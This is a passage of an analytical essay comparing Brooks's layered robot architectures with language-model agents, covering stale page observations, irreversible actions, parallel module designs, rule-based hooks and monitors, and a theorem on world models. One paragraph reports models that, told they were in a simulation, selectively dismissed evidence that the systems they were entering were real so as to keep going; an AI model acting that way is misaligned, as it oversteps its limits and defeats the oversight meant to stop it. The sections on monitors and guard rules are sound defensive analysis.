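The action "click 400 pixels across and 300 down" applies to whatever is at that point, which in the Forbes example was the article in s₁ and the advertisement in s₂. A change of one number can cause the failure, while much larger changes to the page do no harm if the target stays the same.

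Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they built and five real websites. They looked at three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, for example when a pop-up covers a button or a late advertisement pushes an item down the page.
- A value changes. The user says to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, the agent sees a price of $500, and by the time it clicks the price is $700.
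- Something expires, such as a one-time login code.

All ten agents failed when values changed or codes expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three selected elements by their identifiers in the page's code instead of by position on the screen, so if the intended button disappeared, their click usually failed. A failed click is much better than a click on the wrong element, and it gives the agent a chance to look again. But identifiers don't help when a price changes, because the click still lands on the "buy" button.

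The researchers used their own pages and timed the changes to happen after an agent looked and before it acted. Their results therefore show that the agents had almost no protection against such changes, but don't measure how often ordinary browsing goes wrong.

The remedy is ordinary code that watches the page while the model works. Just before the action, the code checks whether anything relevant has changed, and if so it cancels the action and alerts the user. In Brooks's terms this resembles inhibition, because it blocks a command without supplying another. One of the vulnerable agents had failed in all 14 cases, but with the check it had no failures in ten runs of each case. Adding a warning to the model's instructions made no measurable difference, as one would expect, since a more cautious model still acts on an old observation.

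The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds between the last look and the action. If something important on a page changed at random once a minute on average, the chance of a change would be about 15 percent during a 10-second gap and about 0.2 percent during a 0.13-second gap. But many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as rotating advertisements, so the agent would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

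*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same problem between separate commands. An agent reads a calendar, finds three o'clock free, writes an invitation, and books the room several steps later. If somebody takes the room before the agent opens the booking form, a check that starts when the form opens will miss the change. The agent needs to read the calendar again immediately before booking.

Some web APIs offer a better solution that isn't available to a robot. The agent sends its change with the version number of the record it read, and the server rejects the change if the record has been updated since. The server checks the version and makes the change as one operation, so the record can't change in between. Jiang and colleagues would like browsers to offer something similar, letting an agent submit a click along with the conditions for carrying it out.

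### Commands that can't be added

Allen's Avoid module could add the pull of a goal to the push of an obstacle because the sum of two headings is another heading. Clicks can't usefully be combined this way. If one behaviour clicks "Save" at 300 pixels across and another clicks "Cancel" at 500, the average is a click at 400, which lands on nothing or on a third button. Some API calls can't be averaged at all. If one behaviour tries to delete old backups to free disk space and another tries to keep them until an audit is over, there is no intermediate command to send, because a file is either deleted or kept.

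A few software commands are quantities and do blend, such as how many servers to run or the highest price to offer. Builders can also combine preferences instead of commands, as in the earlier example of a robot scoring three headings. An agent booking a flight might have one behaviour that scores price and another that scores convenience:

| Flight | Price | Convenience | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
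| 7 a.m. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 11 a.m. | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 p.m. | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The 11 a.m. flight wins although neither behaviour ranks it first. The behaviours can score every flight because the airline supplies a short list. An agent that writes e-mails or shell commands has no such list, so something must first propose a few candidates for the behaviours to score.

Software does allow another kind of compromise, which is doing several things in the right order. In the backup example, copying the backups to cheaper storage and then deleting the originals would satisfy both behaviours. But neither behaviour would generate this sequence alone, and suppression can't produce it because it only selects one of their commands. Finding the sequence takes something more like the planners Brooks was trying to avoid.

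### Errors that can't be undone

Allen's lowest layer corrected its overshoots, and the architecture relied on this kind of correction throughout. A coding agent can correct its mistakes in a similar way when it works under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file. It can recover from a bad edit in a few turns by running the tests, seeing the failure and restoring the file. This may be one reason coding suits a simple loop of acting and looking.

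Sending an e-mail, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file may be impossible to undo. Kirsh's first premise was that sensing is enough only if the agent can avoid actions that cause irreversible trouble later. Most movements in an office meet that requirement, but a single API call may not. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the user sets a limit of $600 in an online auction, and the current bid rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is working. Bidding then may commit the user to paying more than the limit. They suggest that a second model could judge after each action whether the result matches what the agent intended. This check would catch a navigation mistake on a website early enough to go back, but it would detect a mistaken payment only after the money had gone.

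It makes sense for a builder to sort an agent's commands by whether the agent can reverse them. For reversible commands, acting first and then checking the result works well and takes little effort. The others need a safeguard before the agent acts, such as a person's approval, a rule that vetoes the command, or a simulation of its effects. Rodney's "hands-off" goals were an early form of such a safeguard. The builder can also change the environment so that fewer commands are final, an option Brooks did not have for physical damage such as a broken vase. A trash folder that empties after 30 days leaves time to recover a file deleted by mistake, and saving e-mails as drafts leaves time to fix a badly worded message.

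### What the page leaves out

A software agent can search every file in a project with one grep command, whereas the robot Herbert had to drive from desk to desk. But the agent gets only what it requests, and a search for a name will not necessarily reveal how a value travels from one file to another. SuperCoder's index tracks such links. It improved the agent's ability to find the right files, and the gain was largest for changes involving three or more files, although Bhola and colleagues treat that breakdown as exploratory.

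Web pages hide more, because the real stock level, the age of a login session and the state of a payment are on a server, and the page displays whatever the server last sent. The page check would miss a sold-out item if the page had not yet updated. One-time codes are a particular problem for slow agents. If a code is valid for 30 seconds and the agent takes 10 seconds each to read it, type it and press the button, the code expires just as the agent submits it. The agent starts again with a new code, and the same thing happens. Jiang and colleagues point out that simple retrying under a short time limit can lead to an endless loop or a locked account.

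Hidden state is especially hard for a reactive agent to handle. If a payment form goes blank after submission, the page looks the same before and after the payment, so an agent that keeps no record would pay again. Herbert had a similar problem when its arm hid the can it was reaching for, and a timer was enough to solve it. The paying agent needs either a lasting record of what it has done or another page that shows the payment, such as a list of transactions.

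### Mistakes in seeing

An agent that reads files or API responses gets exact text, but one that works from screenshots has to recognise what is in them, which brings back part of the problem that Etzioni hoped software would avoid.

This is still a weak point for models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about pictures, from reading text to tracking objects, and reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture. Both test vision in general rather than computer use, and screens are tidier than most photographs. Furze also concludes that the latest screen-using agents mostly work, which is fair evidence on the other side.

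Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that misread one screen in a hundred would have only about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 screens without a mistake. Most of those mistakes would be harmless if the next screen revealed them and the agent could go back. Where a website also offers an API, using it for important steps, such as checking a payment amount, removes the risk of misreading the screen.

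An accurate reading helps only if it can change what the agent does. In Allen, a sonar reading of a wall went straight to the modules that turned the wheels, and no written statement could contradict it. A language model receives its instructions and observations in the same text, and it may give the instructions more weight. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described models that were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and that disregarded or misread considerable evidence that the systems they were entering were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing the task.

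## Software agents built in parallel layers

An ordinary language-model agent keeps its instructions, observations and past actions in one text, and one model reads all of it before every action. In OpenAI's Codex, as Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. If each turn added 1,000 tokens (word fragments), a model without this reuse would process about 5 million tokens over 100 turns, though only 100,000 of them would be new. When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation. Part of that list is unreadable to people, so users can't check what Codex kept.

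This is closer to Shakey's design than to Allen's. Every observation goes to one place, which a single decision-maker consults, and no other part of the agent can act. If the decision-maker takes a minute to answer, the agent does nothing for that minute. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), a framework for designing agents, likewise puts a "Reasoning & World Model" subsystem at the centre of the agent, where it combines incoming observations and directs all strategic behaviour. The text in an ordinary agent is less tidy than Shakey's world model because it is a history of what the agent has read.

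Many agents also start sub-agents. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes sub-agents that run in parallel while an orchestrator merges their results. These sub-agents divide up a job, but they are not layered because none of them overrides another's commands.

### Many modules, one memory

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework whose modules run in parallel, and cites Brooks as an inspiration for how they exchange messages. Each module is a small program with one job, such as describing a camera image or summarising recent events, and most do it by calling a language model. A module can sense or act on the outside world, search a shared memory, write to that memory, and send a text message to another module. The messages travel over MQTT, a simple messaging protocol. The shared memory is a database that finds stored text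 by similarity of meaning.

The larger demonstration was ALTER3, an android with 43 air-driven actuators and about 20 modules in three layers. The bottom layer handles movement, sound and images. The middle layer includes modules that summarise the ten latest memories, propose goals for the android, predict what will happen next, and delete memories that seem unnecessary. Three more modules in this layer converse with one another, so that ALTER3 does more than react to visitors. The top layer writes reports on the state of the whole system, and one of its modules uses these reports to rewrite the instructions of modules in the lower layers.

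ALTER3 talked to visitors for about 14 hours at the 2025 architecture biennale in Venice. The published record is a chart of when each module produced output. Some modules ran throughout, while others switched themselves on and off according to the reports and stored memories. The chart shows that many modules can run for that long and change what they are doing without a central schedule.

Maruyama and colleagues also say that the failure of one module does not directly affect the others, and they list robustness among the framework's contributions. They did not test this by stopping a module. They also did not run the android with some modules removed, compare it with an ordinary single loop, or measure how quickly or how well it answered visitors. Their claim of "practically unbounded scalability" is based on a system of about 20 modules.

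The shared memory is the biggest departure from Brooks's design. In one exchange, an inner-dialogue module generated a complaint of boredom and a proposal to juggle flaming torches to hold people's attention. The module that writes ALTER3's autobiography then described the android weighing this idea as "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos". Any module that searched the memory afterwards could find those invented figures. In Brooks's robot Allen, a bad message reached only the modules wired to its source, and the next message overwrote it.

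Rewriting a module's instructions also differs from suppression. It is more like what the leg-lifting modules in Genghis did when they wrote a new value into a register in an earlier stage. As far as the paper describes, a rewritten instruction stays until something changes it again, so if the top layer crashed, the last version would stay in force.

Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues (2025), in *Plantbot*, built a simpler system, a potted plant on a small tracked vehicle. It has five language-model modules:

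- The Vision Agent describes what the camera sees.
- The Sensor Agent turns soil readings into sentences such as "I am thirsty."
- The Chat Agent receives both, talks with people, and passes its conclusions on.
- One Action Agent decides whether to move.
- A second Action Agent turns that decision into motor commands.

The modules run in separate threads or processes and exchange plain sentences. Most keep their last ten messages, but the Vision Agent keeps none. There is no shared memory, and nearly everything goes through the Chat Agent. If that module stopped, the others would keep running, but information about the soil would no longer reach the wheels. Maruyama and colleagues later rebuilt Plantbot on their own framework and replaced the Chat Agent's role as hub with shared memory, so the system now depends on that memory instead.

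Plantbot's only reflex steers the vehicle around a nearby obstacle when the first Action Agent has decided to move. Allen's bottom layer also moved the robot away from a person who walked up while it was standing still.

The team showed Plantbot to the public twice, for three days in May 2024 and four days in early 2025. They found that the modules used different vocabularies, that the vehicle stood still far more often than it moved, and that words such as "move" were common in the Chat Agent's messages just before the vehicle set off. The Action Agents act on those messages, so the last finding mainly confirms that the messages got through. In one published exchange, the Sensor Agent reports dry soil, the Chat Agent asks somebody for water, and the vehicle moves. Masumori and colleagues don't report whether moving ever got the plant watered, how long a response took, or how well a single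 model would have done.

### A fast process beside a slow one

Better measurements come from games that keep running while the model thinks. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used three such games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake a growing snake collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked the player cooks alongside a scripted partner. Each game advanced each time the model had written a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action.

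Their agent, AgileThinker, runs two language models at once. The planner reasons at length about the state of the game when it started thinking, which may be several steps out of date. Near the end of each step, a faster model reads the latest state together with whatever the planner has written so far, finished or not, and chooses the action. Wen and colleagues also timed the games by the clock, with these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

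| Game | AgileThinker | Fast model alone | Planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Each model fails for a different reason when it runs alone. The fast model takes the nearest food and traps the snake a few moves later. The planner detects the trap, but the snake has moved by the time the planner steers it, so it hits a wall. As Wen and colleagues cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the score of AgileThinker, which combines the two, fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast model's score dropped the most as games got harder, from 0.89 to 0.15, compared with a drop from 0.88 to 0.50 for AgileThinker.

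The term "real time" applies only loosely, because in the clock-timed runs the game moved once every six minutes. The method also requires access to the planner's reasoning as it appears. The big commercial providers did not allow this, so the main tests used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

AgileThinker looks more like Helix, the humanoid robot's control system, than like Allen. Only the fast model sends commands, and the planner influences it without overriding anything. The dependence between layers is also the reverse of that in subsumption. Allen's upper layers read data from the lower layers, which had no information about them, whereas AgileThinker's fast model is designed to read the planner's output. If the planner crashed, the fast model could presumably keep playing at roughly the lower score it gets on its own, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

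A single model can also learn when to stop thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. They added each new game state to the model's text as soon as it occurred, and sped up the games as training went on. On tasks held back from training, the model averaged 83 percent of the possible reward, compared with 18 percent for a version of AgileThinker built from the same small model.

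The errors explain part of the gap. In one Frogger task, the game moved every 50 tokens. A model trained without a running clock lost every game because a car hit the frog before the model acted. Another model, which had to answer within 50 tokens, always acted in time but lost 76 percent of its games through faulty reasoning. A third model, which had learned to pace itself, won 69 percent of its games.

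This is evidence against the assumption that timely action needs separate fast and slow parts. It is weaker evidence against fast-slow pairs in general, because both halves of this AgileThinker had learned the games with the clock stopped. Schneider and colleagues did not train a pair under time pressure, as Figure did when it trained the two networks in Helix together. They also tested only one small model, in simple games, and measured time in tokens.

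### Rules as reflexes

Fixed rules that run before or after each action are the closest equivalent in today's software agents to Collide, the module that stopped Allen in front of obstacles. Claude Code calls these rules hooks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a user can register a program that runs whenever the model is about to use a tool. The program receives the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, ask the user about it, defer it or rewrite it. In the manual's example, the model tries to delete a folder, and a short script finds the text "rm -rf" in the command and refuses it. Claude Code then shows the model the reason.

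Refusing a command works like inhibition, since nothing replaces the command, while rewriting it works like suppression. The main difference from Brooks's wires is that the model is notified of a refusal and can try something else, whereas Allen's Runaway module received no signal that Avoid had overridden it.

Hooks can have the same weakness as inhibition when something crashes. If a hook consults a web service and the service fails, the command goes through by default, although the user can choose to block it instead. *Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) proposed an "instinct" layer for robots that refuses unsafe commands from a language model and keeps avoiding obstacles when the model fails. A hook can't act by itself in this way. *Rethinking AI Hardware* (2026) proposes going further, with a bottom layer of finite state machines that takes over the agent's frequently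 repeated habits and runs them without a language model.

The benefit of such rules depends on what the tools already check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four rules on an agent that handles airline bookings. The booking tools carried out any well-formed command, even one the airline's policy forbade, so 78 percent of the agent's failures produced no error message. Each rule read the database just before a change and refused the change if it broke the policy. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the researchers did not repeat that test. In shop tasks where the tools already rejected forbidden changes, the rules did not raise the success rate.

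Almost all of the gain came from one rule, which refused cancellations that the policy did not allow. It fired 161 times and was right every time. The baggage rule fired 42 times and was right twice, and removing it slightly improved the results. The cancellation rule was most useful against a customer who gave false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this case correctly in all 16 runs with the rule and in at most one of 16 without it. The rule reads the booking, so nothing the customer types can change the result. But the rule only blocks actions, and in another task the agent kept running into the refusal and never found a permitted way to finish.

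In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule names an event, a condition and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a different action or make the model reconsider. The developers tested the rules on an agent given household instructions, some of them dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions in a hazard category. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The developers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of hazard, so the test shows that short rules can express those hazards but gives little evidence of how many new ones they would catch.

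General-purpose rules do worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70 percent of successful attacks on agents and also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, these rules would catch about 70 attacks in 10,000 runs and raise about 2,900 false alarms, so users would soon stop reading the alarms.

Fixed rules add little delay. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, about 50,000 times faster than a 10-second model step. In one of its tests, however, it refused a deletion that it should have put to the user. A rule check in *VIGIL* (2026) takes 0.27 seconds, and almost all of its total of 4.38 seconds per run is spent on one model call that translates written instructions into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) does this translation once for each version of a policy and then needs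 no model. On the same airline tasks, a checker that consulted a language model about each decision made 347 calls and did not produce significantly better results.

### Against the original

Brooks's design has five features to look for in these systems: each layer adds a complete behaviour, the layers run in parallel, higher layers override signals on wires, no state is shared by all modules, and lower layers have no information about higher ones.

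| Design | Complete behaviour per layer | Parallel running | Override on a wire | No shared state | Lower layers unaware of higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | No layers | No | No | No, one text holds everything | No layers |
| Concurrent Modular Agent | Only partly; most modules just produce text | Yes | No, the top layer rewrites instructions | No, one shared memory | No, lower modules read the top layer's reports |
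| Plantbot, first version | Only partly; obstacle reflex | Yes | Only the reflex, from below | Yes | No, the reflex waits for a decision to move |
| AgileThinker | Fast model yes, planner no | Yes | No | Yes, apart from the planner's text | No, the fast model reads the planner |
| Hooks and other fixed rules | No, they only check commands | Rules run together, but the agent waits | Yes, from below | Mostly; each rule reads the live data | Yes |

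The rules have overrides but no behaviours, while AgileThinker's fast model is a complete behaviour that nothing overrides. A builder could combine overrides with complete behaviours in ordinary software, and a mailbox is a good place to try this.

### A mailbox in three layers

Layer 0 is a short program that every command to the mail server passes through. It blocks deletions, and if the server returns an error, it stops all commands until a person has looked into it. Once a second, Layer 1 searches the whole mailbox for messages from senders on a newsletter list and moves them to a Newsletters folder. Layer 2 is a language model that works on the user's request and takes about 10 seconds per step.

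The user asks layer 2 to collect everything about a trip to Lisbon in one folder. The airline, which is on the newsletter list, then writes to say the flight has moved to another day. Layer 1 files the message under Newsletters, but layer 2 picks the Lisbon folder.

Suppression replaces layer 1's command with layer 2's on the wire to the mail server. Suppose the override lasts for two of layer 1's checks.

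| Time (seconds) | What happens | Where the message is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The message arrives | Inbox |
| 1 | Layer 1 moves it | Newsletters |
| 10 | Layer 2 sends "move to Lisbon" and suppresses layer 1 | Lisbon |
| 11 and 12 | Layer 1 sends "move to Newsletters", and the override blocks it | Lisbon |
| 13 | The override has ended, and layer 1 moves the message | Newsletters |

Layer 2 overrides layer 1 for three seconds. A module in Genghis would keep control by repeating its command at every tick, but a model that takes 10 seconds per step can't repeat a command that often. The builder could add a small program that repeats the model's latest command, with a time limit in case the model crashes. A simpler fix is to have layer 1 look only in the inbox. Then layer 2 needs to give its command only once, because layer 1 doesn't check the Lisbon folder. The message's location records the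 decision, much as Herbert's closed hand recorded that the robot had found a can.

With inhibition, layer 2 blocks layer 1's output at 10 seconds and sends nothing in its place. The message is already in Newsletters, so it stays there and the user's request fails. Inhibition suits requests such as "leave my inbox alone while I go through it", where the agent should do nothing. A crash in layer 2 does little harm in that case, because layer 1 goes back to sorting.

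Layer 0 needs the opposite order of priority, like Steels's rules, with no wire that lets layer 2 switch off the ban on deleting. If the user asks to delete old messages and layer 2 sends a delete command, layer 0 can refuse it, but the model may then keep retrying, as the airline agent did. Layer 0 can instead move the messages to a folder that the user empties by hand, which does most of what the user asked.

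The lower layers also keep working when a higher one fails. If the model's provider has an outage, layer 1 keeps sorting the mail, whereas a single-loop agent would stop. Layer 0 alone is less useful because, like Collide without Runaway, it can stop actions but not start them.

Suppose the user writes, "I'm on the new flight, so let Ana know when I land." Layer 2 has to compare two booking confirmations that arrived weeks apart and work out which is still valid. The address book has three people called Ana, and the most likely is the one who wrote about the hotel. The sent mail may show that the user has already told her. If the server times out during sending, layer 0 stops everything, and someone has to check whether the message went out before anyone resends it.

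A builder could write a rule for flight changes, but not for every request like this, because each depends on a different combination of messages and on what the user meant. Layers 0 and 1 process one command or one message at a time, and no single message identifies which Ana is meant or why she needs to know. If she is planning to meet the flight and nobody writes to her, she will go to the airport on the wrong day, and nothing in the mailbox will show the mistake until it has happened.

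## Whether capable agents need a predictive world model

To see that Ana may go to the airport on the wrong day, an agent has to predict what will happen if nobody writes to her. Richens and colleagues asked whether every agent that can handle a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They named Brooks as the best-known proponent of the opposite view, that all intelligent behaviour can come from sensing and acting without learned, explicit representations of the world. Brooks defended a slightly weaker view, since he accepted partial models.

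According to one theorem, if an agent does well enough on enough multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves. Such an agent therefore contains a predictive world model, however its builders designed or trained it.

### The setting

The theorem applies to an idealised environment with a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, and never changes. The agent can reach any state from any other through some series of actions.

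A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also specify an action to take there. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternative sequences. The agent succeeds by completing any one of them, and the longest determines the depth. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in five steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. That goal has a depth of 5.

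The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. The agent must meet this relative standard for every goal up to depth n. It can therefore fail often at hard goals and still have a low δ.

Let P be any one of the environment's probabilities of moving to a particular next state. Theorem 1 states that if n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most:

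|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent goals with two alternatives and watching which one it attempts. Suppose a door that swings shut by itself opens on 70 percent of a robot's pushes, and a questioner wants to find this figure. The questioner sets a goal that involves ten pushes and can be met in two ways. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it turns right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it can affect its chance of success only through which alternative it picks.

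| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Choice if δ = 0.1 | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k | At most k |

With δ = 0.1, the robot has to switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 7, so the questioner estimates the probability as 7/10. With δ = 0.5, it can pick the worse alternative when the two are fairly close, so it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes make the estimate more precise, because over many pushes the share of openings is very likely to be close to P.

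The questioner needs only the robot's first turn for each value of k, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The first turn counts as one step and each push as two (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the right result), so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21.

### How accurate the model has to be

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, and at most about 0.053 at depth 201, which allows 100. To halve the bound, the agent has to handle goals about four times as deep.

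For an event with P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, which is larger than P itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Such an event has a 78 percent chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so an agent that thinks it never happens will make the same choices as one that knows the true figure. The bound falls to half of P only at a depth of about 881. For example, if one payment in a hundred charges the customer twice, an agent can be good at fairly long tasks without having learned this.

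The bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1. If an event never happens, an alternative that requires it has no chance of success, and an agent with any δ below 1 can't choose it. Many software commands are almost this predictable. For instance, renaming a file nearly always gives it the new name.

Even a poor agent needs a good model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. For P = 0.5, its error bound is about 0.32 at depth 51 and falls to 0.105 at depth 451, the same bound as for the much better agent at depth 51.

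### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all have to come true at the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent's choices need not reveal anything about how likely its actions are to have particular effects. A robot that only has to get a door open with its next action needs to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 70 and 20 percent or 90 and 10. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is equally good there whatever the probabilities are, so the choices contain no information about them.

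The good regulator theorem of 1970 does not contradict this, although people often quote it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same criticism and also finds that purely immediate goals do not require an accurate model.

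Allen's halt reflex, Collide, had an immediate goal in this sense, as do most of the fixed rules that check a software agent's commands. Theorem 2 supports Brooks here, since a builder can make reflexes like these as good as possible without giving them a predictive model.

### A test in a small environment

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and tested them with goals up to depth 600. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04.

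These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because all of them failed completely at some goals. The procedure worked anyway, so it probably does not require agents to meet the standard on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a related result that uses the average failure rate instead of the worst one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about agents without an explicit model, because every agent in it built a model from its experience and calculated its actions from that model. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the model can be recovered. Recovering a model from an agent that nobody had given one would be more surprising. Richens and colleagues cite other research that found implicit models in networks without an explicit one, but they did not run their procedure on such a network.

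The procedure would also be hard to apply to a real software agent. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A mailbox with only 50 messages, each either read or unread, has more than 10¹⁵ states.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

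For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if δ is below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the door could toss a coin between the two alternatives and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose at random. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, their error is at most about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for other agents.

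Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent does not choose at random. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, one for every order in which the door could open and stay shut. His version needs only two alternatives, such as "the door opens three times in a row" and "the door stays shut once". If P = 0.7, a perfect agent picks three openings over one failure, because 0.7³ is 0.343 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. It picks one failure over four openings in a row, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices place P between about 0.68 and 0.72.

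The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, so it only has to get the first choice between the alternatives right. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

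The argument that capable agents need a world model fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, an agent can achieve every such goal without knowing anything about what lies behind the observations. A web agent whose goal is for a shop to receive a payment has to know something about the server, which it can't see. If its goal is for the page to display "Payment received", it only has to know how the page behaves.

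### What the theorem leaves of Brooks's position

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to a general agent. An agent that can achieve any goal up to a considerable depth has learned how its environment responds to its actions, whether or not anybody intended this. Leaving out the model therefore doesn't let a builder avoid the difficulty of learning about the world. This refutes the strongest version of the view they attribute to Brooks.

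The theorem is consistent with the claim that a robot needs no central world model, because the proof holds even if the information is spread through the whole agent in a form nobody can read. Toto's map, with its separate nodes, is an example of distributed information. Richens and colleagues describe Brooks as rejecting explicit representations, but their theorem establishes only an implicit one.

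It also does not follow that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the best next action for every goal and history would contain the model, because someone could recover the model from the entries. But an agent using the table would only look up actions, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues make the same reservation and claim only that the model exists in the agent's choices. Their paper appeared in the conference proceedings under another title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

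No one could build such a table for a rich environment, though, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent of limited size has to compute its choices from something more compact, and predicting the effects of actions is an obvious way to do that. This makes it plausible that capable agents will use their models, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also does not cover a creature with a few fixed goals. Genghis walked towards people and Herbert collected cans, and neither could have accepted the goals in the proof. Nor does the theorem cover the rules that sort newsletters and block deletions in the mailbox example. The language model above them is closer to a general agent, since a user can ask it for almost anything. The proof needs only about n goals for each probability, so it can apply in part to agents that are competent at only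 some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) develops this into a method that certifies such an agent's model one transition at a time. An agent that can do many things with a calendar and nothing with a spreadsheet would have to know how the calendar behaves. This fits Kirsh's view that sensing alone is enough for some tasks but not for others.

Irreversible actions break the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof depends on repeating an action many times, but an agent can delete the only copy of a file only once. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable agent can predict what such an action will do, although this is where an agent has the most reason to predict before it acts. Real environments also change. A website may be redesigned, and an agent often has to use one it has never seen. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines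 what an agent's memory must contain if the agent has to work out the structure of each environment for itself.

### Simulating a click before making it

Several groups have run experiments on web agents to test whether an explicit prediction step improves a software agent. They usually compare against a "reactive" agent, which proposes one action on each page and carries it out. Such an agent still reads its history and may reason at length in text, so it is much less reactive than Herbert.

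Language models are natural candidates for the simulator. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that their training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach a model something about how environments respond. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) used this idea in an agent called WebDreamer, which works as follows on each page:

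1. A language model proposes several actions.
2. A filter removes the clearly unreasonable ones.
3. For each remaining action, a language model describes in words what would happen.
4. The agent scores these descriptions and carries out the action with the best result.

An alternative is tree search, in which the agent actually tries several actions, looks at the results and goes back. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, 2025) reports a 26.4 percent success rate for this method on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. WebDreamer's developers describe their method as 4 to 5 times more efficient than tree search, and say that going back is often impractical on real websites, where an agent can't undo an order, for example.

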